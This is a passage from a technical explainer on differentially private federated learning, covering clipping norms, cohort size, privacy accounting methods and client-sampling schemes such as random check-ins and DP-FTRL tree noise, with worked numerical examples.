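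The same problem affects q if the operator sets it by dividing a target cohort size by the population size. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) suggests estimating the population with a noisy count, which adds little privacy loss because one client changes the count by only 1. The alternative is *zero-out* adjacency, which replaces a client's data with an empty contribution, so the number of clients stays the same and can be public.

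### The size of the cohort is also a clue

A fixed denominator keeps the cohort's size out of the released model, but the server may still see it. The low privacy loss from random selection assumes that the observer can't tell who took part, and the cohort's exact size gives some information about that. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues warned in 2018 against releasing the size without added noise. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, point out that a federated server typically learns the size from the number of messages it combines.

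Some published variants use the exact number of participating clients. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Local Regularization and Sparsification* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), each client adds a share of the noise and the server divides by the number of clients that took part. The noise on the total is right, but the sensitivity proof for a constant denominator doesn't cover that division unless the number is already public.

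If the cohort size is fixed in advance, the count no longer depends on whether Ana takes part, but the total can shift by more. When a round has exactly 1,250 places and Ana is missing, another client takes hers. The total loses her change and gains the other client's, so it can shift by as much as 2S. The same happens in every full round if the server selects clients at random but turns them away once the round is full. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* used fixed-size rounds and had to switch to a different privacy calculation.

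Feldman and colleagues solve both problems with dummies. Clients send extra messages that contain only zeros, and the server can't tell them from real updates. The numbers of dummies are drawn at random from a public distribution. The server sees only the total number of messages, so the dummies hide the exact number of real updates. If Ana is absent, the analysis can put a dummy in her place, and the sum of the updates changes by S even when the server has a maximum cohort size. In the settings they tested, with a well-chosen distribution, revealing the total number of messages added less than 1% to the privacy loss once the average number of dummies matched the standard deviation of the cohort size. For an expected cohort of 1,250, that would be about 35 dummies a round.

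### How many clients it takes to drown out the noise

The noise in the total has standard deviation zS whether ten clients take part or ten thousand. Dividing by a larger number shrinks it. With equal weights, each model weight receives noise of

σ = zS / (expected number of clients per round)

McMahan and colleagues first trained with 100 clients per round and S = 20. One client could then move the average by 20/100 = 0.2, so z = 1 required noise of 0.2, which destroyed the model's accuracy. Noise of 0.024 had done almost no harm early in training, and later the model's accuracy began to fall slightly above 0.012. They therefore lowered S to 15 and raised the expected cohort to 1,250 clients. This reduced the sensitivity to 15/1,250 = 0.012, so z = 1 now required noise of only 0.012, which had little effect on accuracy.

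An individual value of 0.2 is small, but each of the model's 1.35 million weights gets its own draw, so the length of the whole noise vector is about σ times the square root of 1.35 million, or 1,162σ. The table compares this with S, the maximum length of an average of clipped changes. The last two rows show settings the paper also tested.

| Clip norm S | Expected clients per round | Noise per weight at z = 1 | Length of the noise vector |
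|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.2 | 232 |
| 15 | 1,250 | 0.012 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,667 | 0.006 | 7 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 0.003 | 3.5 |

In the first row, the noise is more than eleven times as long as the largest possible signal. In the second, the two are about the same length. Training can still work in that case because each round's noise points in a new random direction, so much of it cancels over thousands of rounds, while the clients' changes keep pointing towards better predictions.

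The fix requires more computation, in experiments as well as in deployment, because each round now uses 1,250 phones instead of 100. McMahan and colleagues therefore looked for a shortcut for their experiments. They trained one model with an expected 1,250 clients per round and another with 100, both with S = 15 and noise of 0.012. The second has no meaningful privacy guarantee, as its noise multiplier is only 0.08, but the two accuracy curves were almost identical. Researchers can therefore use a run with few clients to predict the accuracy of a private run with many, and later papers rely heavily on this. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* simulated 10 users per round with z = 0.01 and multiplied both by 100 to describe a realistic deployment. Andrew and colleagues used 100 clients per round to estimate the cohorts that six different tasks would need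 for ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁹ in a population of a million. The estimates ranged from 570 clients for a model trained on Shakespeare to 8,550 for models trained on Stack Overflow posts. These extrapolations assume that a larger cohort reduces the noise and does not otherwise affect training, which the comparison of 100 and 1,250 clients supports for one model on one dataset.

### One gradient per client: DP-FedSGD

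The same paper includes a simpler variant, DP-FedSGD, which leaves the server's part unchanged. The client computes a single gradient on a batch of its records, which may be all of them, multiplies it by the learning rate, clips the result to length S and returns it. Privacy is still user-level because the clip applies to the client's one combined gradient.

DP-FedSGD can use a much smaller clip norm than DP-FedAvg because a single step is shorter than the sum of twenty. It also tolerates less noise, probably for the same reason. In the Reddit experiments, S = 2 and noise of 0.002 looked reasonable for DP-FedSGD, and S = 15 and noise of 0.01 for DP-FedAvg. At z = 1 the cohort has to be S/σ, which gives 1,000 clients for DP-FedSGD and 1,500 for DP-FedAvg. (The paper swaps these two numbers.) The demands per round are therefore similar, but DP-FedSGD needs many more rounds to reach the same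 accuracy, and every round weakens the privacy guarantee. With 5,000 clients per round, epsilon rises from 3.81 after 3,000 rounds to 8.92 after 20,000. McMahan and colleagues concluded that several local steps are worthwhile even in a data centre, where communication is less of a constraint.

### Clipping layer by layer

A neural network consists of layers, and one round may change some of them far more than others. *Flat clipping* ignores this and treats the whole change as one long vector with one limit. *Per-layer clipping* gives each layer j its own limit S_j. The overall limit is then

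S = √(S_1² + S_2² + … + S_m²)

and the sensitivity bounds hold as before. The Reddit model has 11 separate blocks of weights. With S = 20 and equal limits, each block gets 20/√11, or about 6. Suppose that a client's change has length 15 and lies almost entirely in one block. Flat clipping leaves it alone, while per-layer clipping cuts it to 6. In exchange, per-layer clipping stops one restless block from using up the allowance of all the others. On this model the choice hardly mattered. For any S between 10 and 20, clipping had at most a small effect on the speed of learning.

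Separate limits also permit separate noise levels. In the 2018 paper, McMahan, Andrew and colleagues show how to account for them together. If group g has clip norm S_g and its total receives noise σ_g, the whole release is equivalent to one with the noise multiplier

z = 1 / √(Σ (S_g/σ_g)²)

Eleven groups that each have a noise multiplier of 1 have a combined multiplier of only 0.3, because one client can contribute to all eleven. The designer can give a large layer a bigger share of the allowance than a small one, or protect other statistics, such as accuracy figures, under the same budget.

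The choice between a single clipping limit and a separate limit for each layer mattered a good deal in speech recognition. *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023) found that the length of clients' changes differed greatly between layers. Under a single limit, the noise overwhelmed the changes to the attention layers, which relate different parts of the recording to each other. Per-layer clipping at the same noise level brought the word error rate to 21.2%, compared with 19.1% without noise. The stated guarantee of ε = 7.2 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is another extrapolation, which assumes about 70 million clients with some 200,000 in each round.

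### Choosing the clip norm

Cheng and colleagues write the error in one client's noisy update as the sum of two parts. For a change of length L in a model with d weights, where the cohort of m clients shares the noise, the mean squared error per weight is at most

max(0, L − S)² / d + z²S² / m

The first part comes from clipping and disappears once S reaches L. The second comes from noise and grows with the square of S. A good value of S balances the two and depends on L, which nobody knows before training. Cheng and colleagues try to reduce L by adding a penalty during local training whenever the length of a client's change exceeds S. McMahan and colleagues had tried a simpler penalty on the length of every change and saw no benefit.

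The best clipping bound S also changes during training. McMahan and colleagues found that values between 10 and 12.6 worked well early on, but that after 4,885 rounds it was better to lower S to 7.9 and reduce the noise in proportion. This keeps the noise multiplier, and therefore the privacy loss per round, unchanged. However, they found these values by repeated trial on public data, and each trial on private data adds to the total privacy loss.

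*Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Geyer, Klein and Nabi, 2017) included an automatic rule for setting the clipping bound S from the start: in each round, the server sets S to the median length of the changes it has just received. The method was developed independently of McMahan's group, at the same time, and follows the same steps: train locally, clip the whole change, add noise to the sum, and divide. The server takes a random subset of fixed size m, weights all clients equally, and stops once delta passes a threshold for ε = 8. It adds no noise to the median, which the paper admits is strictly speaking a violation of privacy, so the stated guarantee doesn't quite hold. The paper also gives the variance of the noise in the average as S²σ²/m, when it should be S²σ²/m² after dividing by m, and so understates how much a larger cohort helps. On handwritten digits, with most clients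 holding only two of the ten digits, the method reached 78% accuracy with 100 clients, 92% with 1,000 and 96% with 10,000, compared with 97% for ordinary federated averaging with 100 clients. The trend fits the arithmetic above, but the results for larger populations somewhat overstate the method's performance, because every client had 600 images and the experiment filled 10,000 clients by reusing the same images.

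Andrew and colleagues make the median private. Each client returns one extra bit with its clipped change: 1 if the change was already within the clip norm, 0 if it was too long. The server adds up the bits, adds Gaussian noise, and divides by the expected number of clients to get b, a noisy estimate of the fraction that needed no clipping. It then updates

S ← S · exp(−0.2 · (b − 0.5))

If 70% of the changes fit, S falls by about 4%. If none fit, it rises by about 10%. S settles at the median size of the changes, where half of them fit. A target other than 0.5 would make it track a different quantile. Because S changes by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, it can start far from the right value. It should start low, because the noise is proportional to S, and the noise from a clip norm that is much too high could swamp the model in the first few rounds. A clip norm that is ten times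 too low catches up in about 23 rounds.

The extra bit weakens the privacy guarantee very little. It acts as one more group of values with its own noise, so the formula for groups gives the combined multiplier. If the server counts each bit as plus or minus one half, a client can change the sum by only 0.5. For 100 clients, Andrew and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to this sum, which keeps the estimated fraction within 0.1 of the true value about 95% of the time. Keeping the overall multiplier at 1 then requires a multiplier of 1.005 on the model updates, or 0.5% more noise. With 1,250 clients, and noise on the sum scaled up in proportion, the model updates need only about 0.003% more noise.

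On five of six tasks, clipping at the median did about as well as the best fixed clip norm chosen in hindsight. The lengths of clients' changes ranged from 0.22 to 135 across the six tasks. On the sixth, a simple classifier for Stack Overflow posts, median clipping scored 51.5 against 56.1, because that task did best with a very low clip norm. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) applied the method to individual layers in centralised training. Each layer's limit followed its own private quantile, which removed the loss of accuracy that fixed per-layer limits had caused.

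Adaptive clipping worked less well for Google's Gboard. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used it with a related algorithm, DP-FTRL, which has to restart whenever the clip norm changes because its noise carries over from round to round. With cohorts of thousands of phones, a fixed clip norm gave equal or slightly better models and failed less often. One adaptive run, for German next-word prediction, made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. Adaptive clipping still helped the team choose a fixed value in a run for British English, where the estimated clip norm levelled off and the team could then fix it at 5.

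## How does the privacy loss add up over many rounds?

Clipping and noise limit what one round reveals about a client, but training takes thousands of rounds. In the Reddit run with an expected 1,250 clients per round and z = 1, a client has ρ = 0.5 for a round if the observer knows it is in the cohort. If the same client took part in all 3,000 rounds, ρ would reach 1,500 and epsilon about 1,850. McMahan and colleagues report an epsilon of 1.97 at δ = 10⁻⁹. Their figure is much lower because each client joins only about five of the 3,000 rounds and the observer doesn't know which five, an effect called *amplification by sampling*.

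### The loss in one round

The *sampled Gaussian mechanism* picks each client independently with probability q, adds up the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, proved that its privacy loss is never worse than in a problem about a single number. If the observer knows who else is in the cohort and what their updates are, they can subtract those updates from the noisy total. The remainder, measured along Ana's update in units of the clip norm, is a number x. If Ana isn't in the dataset, x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation z. If she is, the mean is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

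The privacy loss at x is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

L(x) = ln(1 − q + q · e^((2x − 1) / (2z²)))

The table gives its value for the Reddit settings, where q is about 1/611 and z = 1.

| Observed x | Loss if the observer knows Ana joined the round | Loss if the draw is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.14 |
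| 8 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

Noise alone produces an x above 3 about once in 740 rounds, and even then the odds that Ana is in the dataset rise by only 2%. But at an extreme output such as x = 8, her presence is the more likely explanation even though she rarely takes part, and the privacy loss is substantial.

In ordinary rounds, the privacy loss is proportional to the sampling rate q and can be positive or negative. These losses nearly cancel, leaving an average proportional to q². Halving q therefore cuts the average loss per round to about a quarter. The reduction is smaller when the noise is weak. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that sampling multiplies a small epsilon by roughly q but reduces a large one much less. With q = 0.01, the standard formula ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) reduces an epsilon of 1 to 0.017, but an epsilon of 10 only to 5.4.

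### Why moments add

The loss L is random because x is. The total loss over T rounds is the sum of T such variables, and an accountant bounds the chance that this sum is large. The *moments accountant*, introduced in 2016, uses the average of e^(λL) for a positive number λ. Each round has a fresh draw and fresh noise, so the averages for separate rounds multiply and their logarithms add. If m(λ) is the largest possible logarithm for one round, the sum of the logarithms over T rounds is at most T · m(λ). This holds even though each round starts from a model that depends on earlier rounds, because m(λ) is a bound for any starting model.

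Markov's inequality then limits the chance that the total loss exceeds ε to e^(T·m(λ) − λε). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

ε = (T · m(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

Every λ gives a valid epsilon, and the accountant reports the smallest it finds.

For the Reddit run, the best whole-number λ is 11, which gives an m of about 0.00034. Over 3,000 rounds, m adds up to 1.02, and ln(1/δ) is 20.7, so epsilon is 1.98, close to the published 1.97. Only 0.09 of this comes from the 3,000 rounds, and the other 1.88 comes from converting to a delta of 10⁻⁹. Another 2,000 rounds would raise epsilon to just 2.04.

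A larger λ would shrink the conversion term, but it also gives more weight to extreme outputs. At λ = 12, m is already fifteen times as large, and epsilon would be about 3. The weight on extreme outputs is also why zCDP can't account for sampling. It requires a bound at every order, and at very high orders the sampled mechanism is hardly more private than the unsampled one.

### From moments to the whole distribution

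For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gives an epsilon of 1.26. The best earlier composition theorem gives 9.34 because it uses only each step's epsilon and delta, not the noise distribution.

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, based a definition of privacy on the same bookkeeping. The Rényi divergence of order α is the log moment for λ = α − 1, divided by λ, so the divergences of successive rounds add in the same way. Two years later, Mironov and colleagues gave a numerical procedure for sampled Gaussian noise that works for any order above 1, whereas the earlier one handled only whole-number orders. The divergence depends on which of the two outputs comes first. They proved that it is at least as large when the output with the client's data comes first, so the accountant needs to compute only that direction.

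Rényi accounting still compresses the loss into a set of moments and then bounds the tail from them. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, kept the entire *privacy loss distribution* (PLD) instead. The method has four steps:

1. Find two output distributions for one round that are at least as easy to tell apart as any the real mechanism can produce. For the sampled Gaussian mechanism, these are the two distributions of x above.
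2. Compute the distribution of the loss L and round it to a fine grid.
3. Combine the distribution with itself T times by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum. The fast Fourier transform makes this quick.
4. Read off delta for any epsilon as the average of max(1 − e^(ε − L), 0) over the total loss L.

The last formula is exact, so step 4 adds no error from a tail bound. The main source of error is the rounding in step 2. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, reduced that error enough to compose T identical rounds in time that grows with √T, compared with T^1.5 for the best previous method. Their upper and lower bounds on epsilon almost coincide. Using these bounds as a reference, they found that Rényi accounting substantially overestimates epsilon and that an accountant based on Gaussian differential privacy and the central limit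 theorem underestimates it. Underestimation is worse because the reported guarantee may be false.

PLD accounting improves on Rényi accounting most for short runs. Ponomareva and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of a million examples, batches of 5,000, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. For one pass over the data, Rényi accounting gives an epsilon of 1.2 and PLD accounting gives 0.59. For 100 passes, the figures are 4.95 and 4.62. By a rough calculation, an exact accountant would give the Reddit run an epsilon below 1, about half the published figure, with no change to the training.

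PLD accounting can underestimate the privacy loss if it considers only the pair of datasets that is worst for a single round. In *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) showed that this pair need not be the worst over many rounds. For sampled Laplace noise, removing a record is always the worse case in a single round, but adding one can be worse after several rounds. The remedy is to run the calculation for both removing and adding a record and take the larger result, as Google's library does. Lebeda and colleagues searched for a similar failure with Gaussian noise and found none, but they did not prove that none exists.

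### Population, cohort and rounds

McMahan and colleagues used the 2016 accountant to compute epsilon for several hypothetical deployments, setting δ = K^−1.1, where K is the number of clients. The table shows most of their results.

| Clients K | Expected cohort | z | ε after 1 round | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 7.50 |
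| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 8.49 | 187.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Population and cohort size affect epsilon mainly through their ratio, the sampling rate q. A cohort of 100 from 100,000 clients and a cohort of 1,000 from a million both have q = 0.001, and their epsilons differ mostly because the second uses a smaller delta. With a million clients, raising the cohort from 1,000 to 10,000 increases epsilon from 1.39 to 8.49 after 10,000 rounds. With a billion clients and a cohort of 1,000, epsilon is only 0.88 after a million rounds.

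For a million clients, a cohort of 1,000 and z = 1, the exact epsilon for one round is about 0.03, which follows directly from the formula for L(x). The table's first column lists 1.17 because the 2016 accountant's bound always includes the conversion term. After 10,000 rounds the true figure is roughly 0.6, against 1.39 in the table. Every entry is a valid upper bound, but the rows understate how much epsilon grows with more rounds. In this example it grows about twentyfold, while the table shows an increase of less than a fifth.

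A larger cohort is still attractive because it dilutes the noise in the average. Ponomareva and colleagues advise that larger batches usually help more than the stronger privacy amplification from small ones. Ideally, a large cohort is sampled from a much larger population. For the most accurate private Reddit model, with 5,000 clients per round and 763,430 users in total, McMahan and colleagues calculated an epsilon of 4.63 after 5,000 rounds. They calculated that epsilon would be 1.15 with 100 million users and everything else unchanged, but nobody trained a model on that many users.

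### What must hold in every round

An accountant computes epsilon from q, z, T and δ. The calculation does not verify that the training matched these inputs, so the resulting epsilon is valid only under several conditions.

Every phone must clip its update. If a faulty phone sends an unclipped update of length 10S when z = 1, it shifts the total by ten standard deviations of the noise, which is enough to expose the phone in one round.

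The noise must be fresh in each round and independent of the data. If a server used the same noise twice, anyone could subtract one noisy total from the other and see the exact difference between two rounds. A predictable random seed is just as bad. Settings such as the clip norm may depend on earlier noisy outputs, which are already public as far as the analysis is concerned, but a setting computed from raw updates, like the un-noised median of Geyer and colleagues, reveals something the accountant doesn't count. (Some training methods deliberately reuse noise across rounds, and they need a different analysis.)

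The server must draw clients independently, at the rate used to calculate the privacy loss. If Ana's phone joins five times as often, her privacy loss per round is roughly 25 times the calculated value, because the loss grows with the square of the sampling rate q. Drawing clients at the right average rate but by a different procedure can also invalidate the guarantee.

The small epsilon holds only if the observer doesn't know which users were drawn for each round. Suppose Ana joins five rounds of the Reddit run and the observer knows which ones. Each of those rounds has ρ = 0.5, and the total of 2.5 converts to an epsilon of 16.9 instead of 1.97. A server that invites phones by name has a record of which rounds she joined. Secure aggregation would hide Ana's update from the server, but not her participation. The epsilon of 1.97 therefore applies to people who see only the models.

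A client's data must affect the model only through its clipped update, but it is easy to overlook other ways it can do so. A keyboard model needs a vocabulary, and a word list compiled from users' typing could reveal a rare name before training starts. McMahan and colleagues took their 10,000 words from a separate collection of web text and noted that a fully private system would need a private method for finding common words. Clients' data also affects the model if accuracy on that data determines when training stops, or if clients are favoured because their data look informative, since the selection then depends on the data.

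Finally, the accountant must include every round of every training run on the private data, including failed runs and those used only to choose a learning rate. If a team trains twenty models of 3,000 rounds each with the Reddit settings, it can treat them as one run of 60,000 rounds. By the formula above, epsilon rises to about 3.7, far below the 39 that simple addition would give. The team can then release all twenty models under that guarantee.

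Releasing only the best model may not reduce the privacy loss if the number of runs is fixed. The best of ten models scores badly only if all ten do. If one client's data can change the chance of a bad run by a factor of e^ε, it can change the chance of ten bad runs by a factor of e^(10ε). *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) avoids this by randomly choosing both the number of runs and the settings for each. The best model may then score badly because there was only one run, which keeps one client's influence on the outcome small. According to *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024), the privacy loss rises only by a constant factor with this method. The paper also constructs a case where the actual loss almost reaches the general bound, and criticizes researchers for often ignoring the privacy loss from tuning.

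### Why the intermediate models are covered

The privacy accountant adds up the loss from all T noisy averages, as if the server published every one. Each intermediate model is the starting model plus the noisy averages so far, so by post-processing the guarantee covers the whole sequence of models. A company can therefore release an intermediate model each week without increasing the epsilon computed for the T rounds.

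Keeping the intermediate models secret doesn't lower the reported epsilon. Ganesh points out that the accounting is tight for an observer who sees every model. An observer who sees only the last model may learn much less. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) discusses proofs of this, but they need assumptions such as convexity, which neural networks don't satisfy.

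### Accounting for one draw while running another

Independent draws, or *Poisson sampling*, produce batches of varying size and need random access to the data, which is awkward in a data centre. Most software instead shuffles the data, cuts it into equal batches and works through them. Many developers train this way but report the epsilon for Poisson sampling. Chua and colleagues tested whether the difference matters.

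For one pass over the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 10⁻⁶ and a noise multiplier of 0.5, epsilon is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. Using the data in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling provides almost no privacy amplification here. When the noise multiplier is raised to 1.3, both values are small but still far apart, with epsilon below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

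The other records cause the problem. Suppose that every record except Ana's contributes −1 and that each batch holds b records. A batch without Ana's record sums to −b. The batch with her record sums to −b + 2 if she contributes 1, or to −b + 1 if the server has replaced her data with an empty contribution. In both cases, an observer can identify her batch by its sum. Under Poisson sampling, whether the other records are included doesn't depend on whether Ana's is, so they reveal nothing about her.

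Poisson sampling doesn't always compare favourably, because shuffling has the smaller delta when epsilon is sufficiently large. Chua and colleagues also proved only a lower bound on epsilon for shuffling, and only for a single pass. Their result shows that the common practice can be badly wrong, but it doesn't give the correct epsilon.

Lebeda and colleagues studied fixed-size batches drawn afresh in each round, which are closer to what a federated server does when it fills a set number of places. The total can then shift by twice the clip norm, so the server needs exactly twice the noise for the same guarantee. Fixed rounds of 1,250 Reddit clients at z = 1 would have only as much protection as independent draws (Poisson sampling) at z = 0.5. Without the extra noise, epsilon can be much larger. With q = 0.001, a noise multiplier of 0.8, 10,000 rounds and δ = 10⁻⁶, it is 0.96 for Poisson sampling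 and 15.26 for fixed-size batches. The gap is widest when the sampling rate is low and the noise multiplier is near or below 1. At high sampling rates, the noise that gives an epsilon of 5 under Poisson sampling gives about 10 with fixed-size batches.

The practice has continued despite these warnings. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) found no earlier use of Poisson sampling for private training on a massive dataset, and *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes the mismatch between shuffled training and Poisson-based privacy accounting as common even in state-of-the-art implementations. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026) reported that many large implementations still use shuffling for efficiency.

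Better accountants are available for sampling schemes other than Poisson. In *random allocation*, each record goes into one randomly chosen batch out of t, independently of the other records. Finding the noise level for a given guarantee used to take several hours. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) presents a method that takes a few minutes on a laptop, so developers who use random allocation no longer have a good reason to use the Poisson figure instead.

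### Clients with unequal sampling rates

Under independent draws with a fixed denominator, Ana's loss L(x) depends only on her own sampling rate q and the noise, so clients with different rates have different guarantees from the same training run. If some of a million phones join each round with probability 0.001 and others with probability 0.01, then for z = 1, epsilon after 10,000 rounds is 1.39 for the first group and 8.49 for the second, according to the table of hypothetical deployments. A single epsilon for the whole model has to be the larger one. An accountant that uses the average rate would understate the loss of the phones that take part most often.

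Xu, Hu and Kotevska (2025), in *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, use unequal rates on purpose. They sort clients into groups by how much privacy each client wants and give each group m its own sampling rate q_m. Their condition for the group's noise multiplier is

z_m² ≥ 7 · q_m² · T · (ε_m + 2 ln(1/δ)) / ε_m²

To keep epsilon fixed, doubling the sampling rate requires four times the noise variance, and doubling the number of rounds requires twice the variance. A group that wants half the epsilon can get it with about four times the variance or by taking part about half as often, though taking part less often reduces its data's influence on the model.

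The proof relies on privacy amplification, but Xu and colleagues also want protection from a curious server. In their method, the server picks the clients, so it knows who took part, and the reduction in privacy loss from q_m doesn't apply to what the server can learn.

In a real keyboard deployment, charging habits and wi-fi access determine how often each phone can take part. The server may not know these participation rates, and without them it can't compute epsilon from the formulas that combine sampling and noise.

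## What if the server cannot choose clients at random?

The epsilon of 1.97 for the Reddit run holds only if the server selects each client independently, with a known probability, in every round. No server can do this with real phones, because a phone joins only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi, and the phone must initiate contact with the server. Balle, Kairouz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins* that the server by design can't address particular clients and may not know how many there are.

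Some phones are also more likely to be selected than others. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) followed a Japanese language model for Gboard through 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never completed it, for example because they stopped meeting the conditions for taking part. The server was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. With 6,500 phones per round, those that contributed joined more than twice on average.

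### What is left without amplification

If the observer may know when a client takes part, each round costs that client ρ = 1/(2z²). With independent noise in every round, a client that joins P rounds has

ρ = P / (2z²)

The guarantee has to cover the client that joins most often. If that client joins P rounds, keeping ρ at 0.5 requires z = √P, which is 2 for four rounds and 55 for 3,000. The formula doesn't include the population size, so a large population helps only by keeping P small, but it holds however the server picks clients.

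### Letting clients pick their own round

Balle and colleagues moved the random choice from the server to the clients. Training is divided into m time slots. Each client decides with probability p₀ to take part, then picks one slot at random and contacts the server in that slot. In each slot, the server chooses one of the clients that contacted it, asks for an update and turns the others away. If no client contacted it, the server applies a dummy update containing only noise.

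Each client also adds noise to its own update, enough for a local guarantee of ε₀. The random slot then strengthens the guarantee against anyone who sees only the models. For ε₀ below 1 and δ below 0.01,

ε ≤ 7 p₀ ε₀ √(ln(1/δ) / m)

With a million clients, 10,000 slots, p₀ = 0.01, ε₀ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, epsilon is at most 0.0013. The server doesn't need to know the number of clients to compute this bound, but about 37% of the slots will be empty and add noise without any learning.

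The result is much weaker for Gaussian noise, the usual choice in deep learning, because its local guarantee has a non-zero delta. The theorem for that case replaces every ε₀ in the exact version of the formula with 8ε₀. In the same example, it gives an epsilon of 0.21. For ε₀ = 1, it gives an epsilon of more than 200, which is far worse than the local guarantee.

One variant lets each client choose a slot within its own window of availability, since few phones are available throughout training. Another averages the updates of all clients that check in, which avoids dummy updates but requires that participating clients don't collude.

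All versions need a trusted server, because the server sees who checks in. Balle and colleagues proved accuracy results for convex problems but trained no neural networks, and they acknowledged that their assumptions would not hold in every real system. According to the paper's 2020 NeurIPS meta-review, reviewers were concerned that the method was "not fully practical", although practicality was its main motivation. One difficulty is that a phone may have to count the rounds the server completes while the phone is available to choose among them evenly.

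In *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2022), each available client decides at random whether to join each round, then draws a random subset of its own records. A client can compute its own privacy loss without knowing how many others took part. But the server must still be trusted, and the guarantee is only sample-level, so it doesn't suit a keyboard model. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins* (Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi, 2022) removes the need for a trusted server but requires someone to run a trusted shuffler.

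### Noise in a binary tree

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, changed the noise instead of relying on amplification. Their method is called DP-FTRL ("differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader"). Each model is the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far, so the noise that matters is the noise in that sum. If each round's noise is independent, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum grows with √t, where t is the number of rounds. DP-FTRL correlates the noise across rounds so that this standard deviation grows much more slowly.

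For eight rounds, the server builds this tree:

```
                 1–8
         1–4             5–8
     1–2     3–4     5–6     7–8
    1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

Each of the 15 nodes holds the sum of the clipped updates from the rounds it covers, plus its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation zS. A client that joins only round 3 contributes to four nodes, which cover rounds 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. It can shift each node by at most S and so the whole tree by at most √4 · S = 2S, which gives ρ = 4/(2z²).

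To get the running sum after round 7, the server adds nodes 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the sum contains three draws of noise instead of seven. After round 8 it needs only the top node. To match the privacy of independent noise with z = 1, the tree needs z = 2, because each time a client participates, its update is included in four nodes. The table compares the tree with independent noise at equal privacy for clients that participate once.

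| After round | Nodes in the sum | Noise variance, tree | Noise variance, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 12 | 7 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 4 | 8 |

The tree has a higher average variance than independent noise over eight rounds, but a much lower one over long runs. With 1,024 rounds, one participation touches 11 nodes and no running sum needs more than ten, so the tree's variance never exceeds 110 S², while that of independent noise reaches 1,024 S².

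The tree's noise also jumps between some rounds, such as 7 and 8. Kairouz and colleagues got better models by adding momentum, which blends each step with earlier ones, and they conjecture that it helps by smoothing these jumps. They also reduce the noise by using redundant estimates in the tree. For example, nodes 1–2 and 3–4 add up to a second estimate of node 1–4, and combining the two estimates is more accurate than using either alone.

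### When a client comes back

A client's second participation can add more privacy loss than its first. Suppose Ana joins rounds 1 and 5 in a binary tree over eight rounds. Her updates enter six lower nodes once each and the top node twice. Each node she enters once adds 1 to the squared sensitivity, and a node she enters twice adds 2² = 4, so the total is 10. If she joins rounds 1 and 2 instead, she enters two leaves once each and three higher nodes twice each, for a total of 14. With independent noise in each round, the total would be 2 in both cases.

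The guarantee therefore depends on two limits. MaxP is the largest number of rounds that any client joins, and MinSep is the smallest number of rounds between two participations by the same client. The accountant searches for the worst schedule that these limits allow and computes

ρ = (sum of c² over all nodes) / (2z²)

where c is the number of times the client enters a node. Clients can otherwise take part in any order, even one that an adversary chose.

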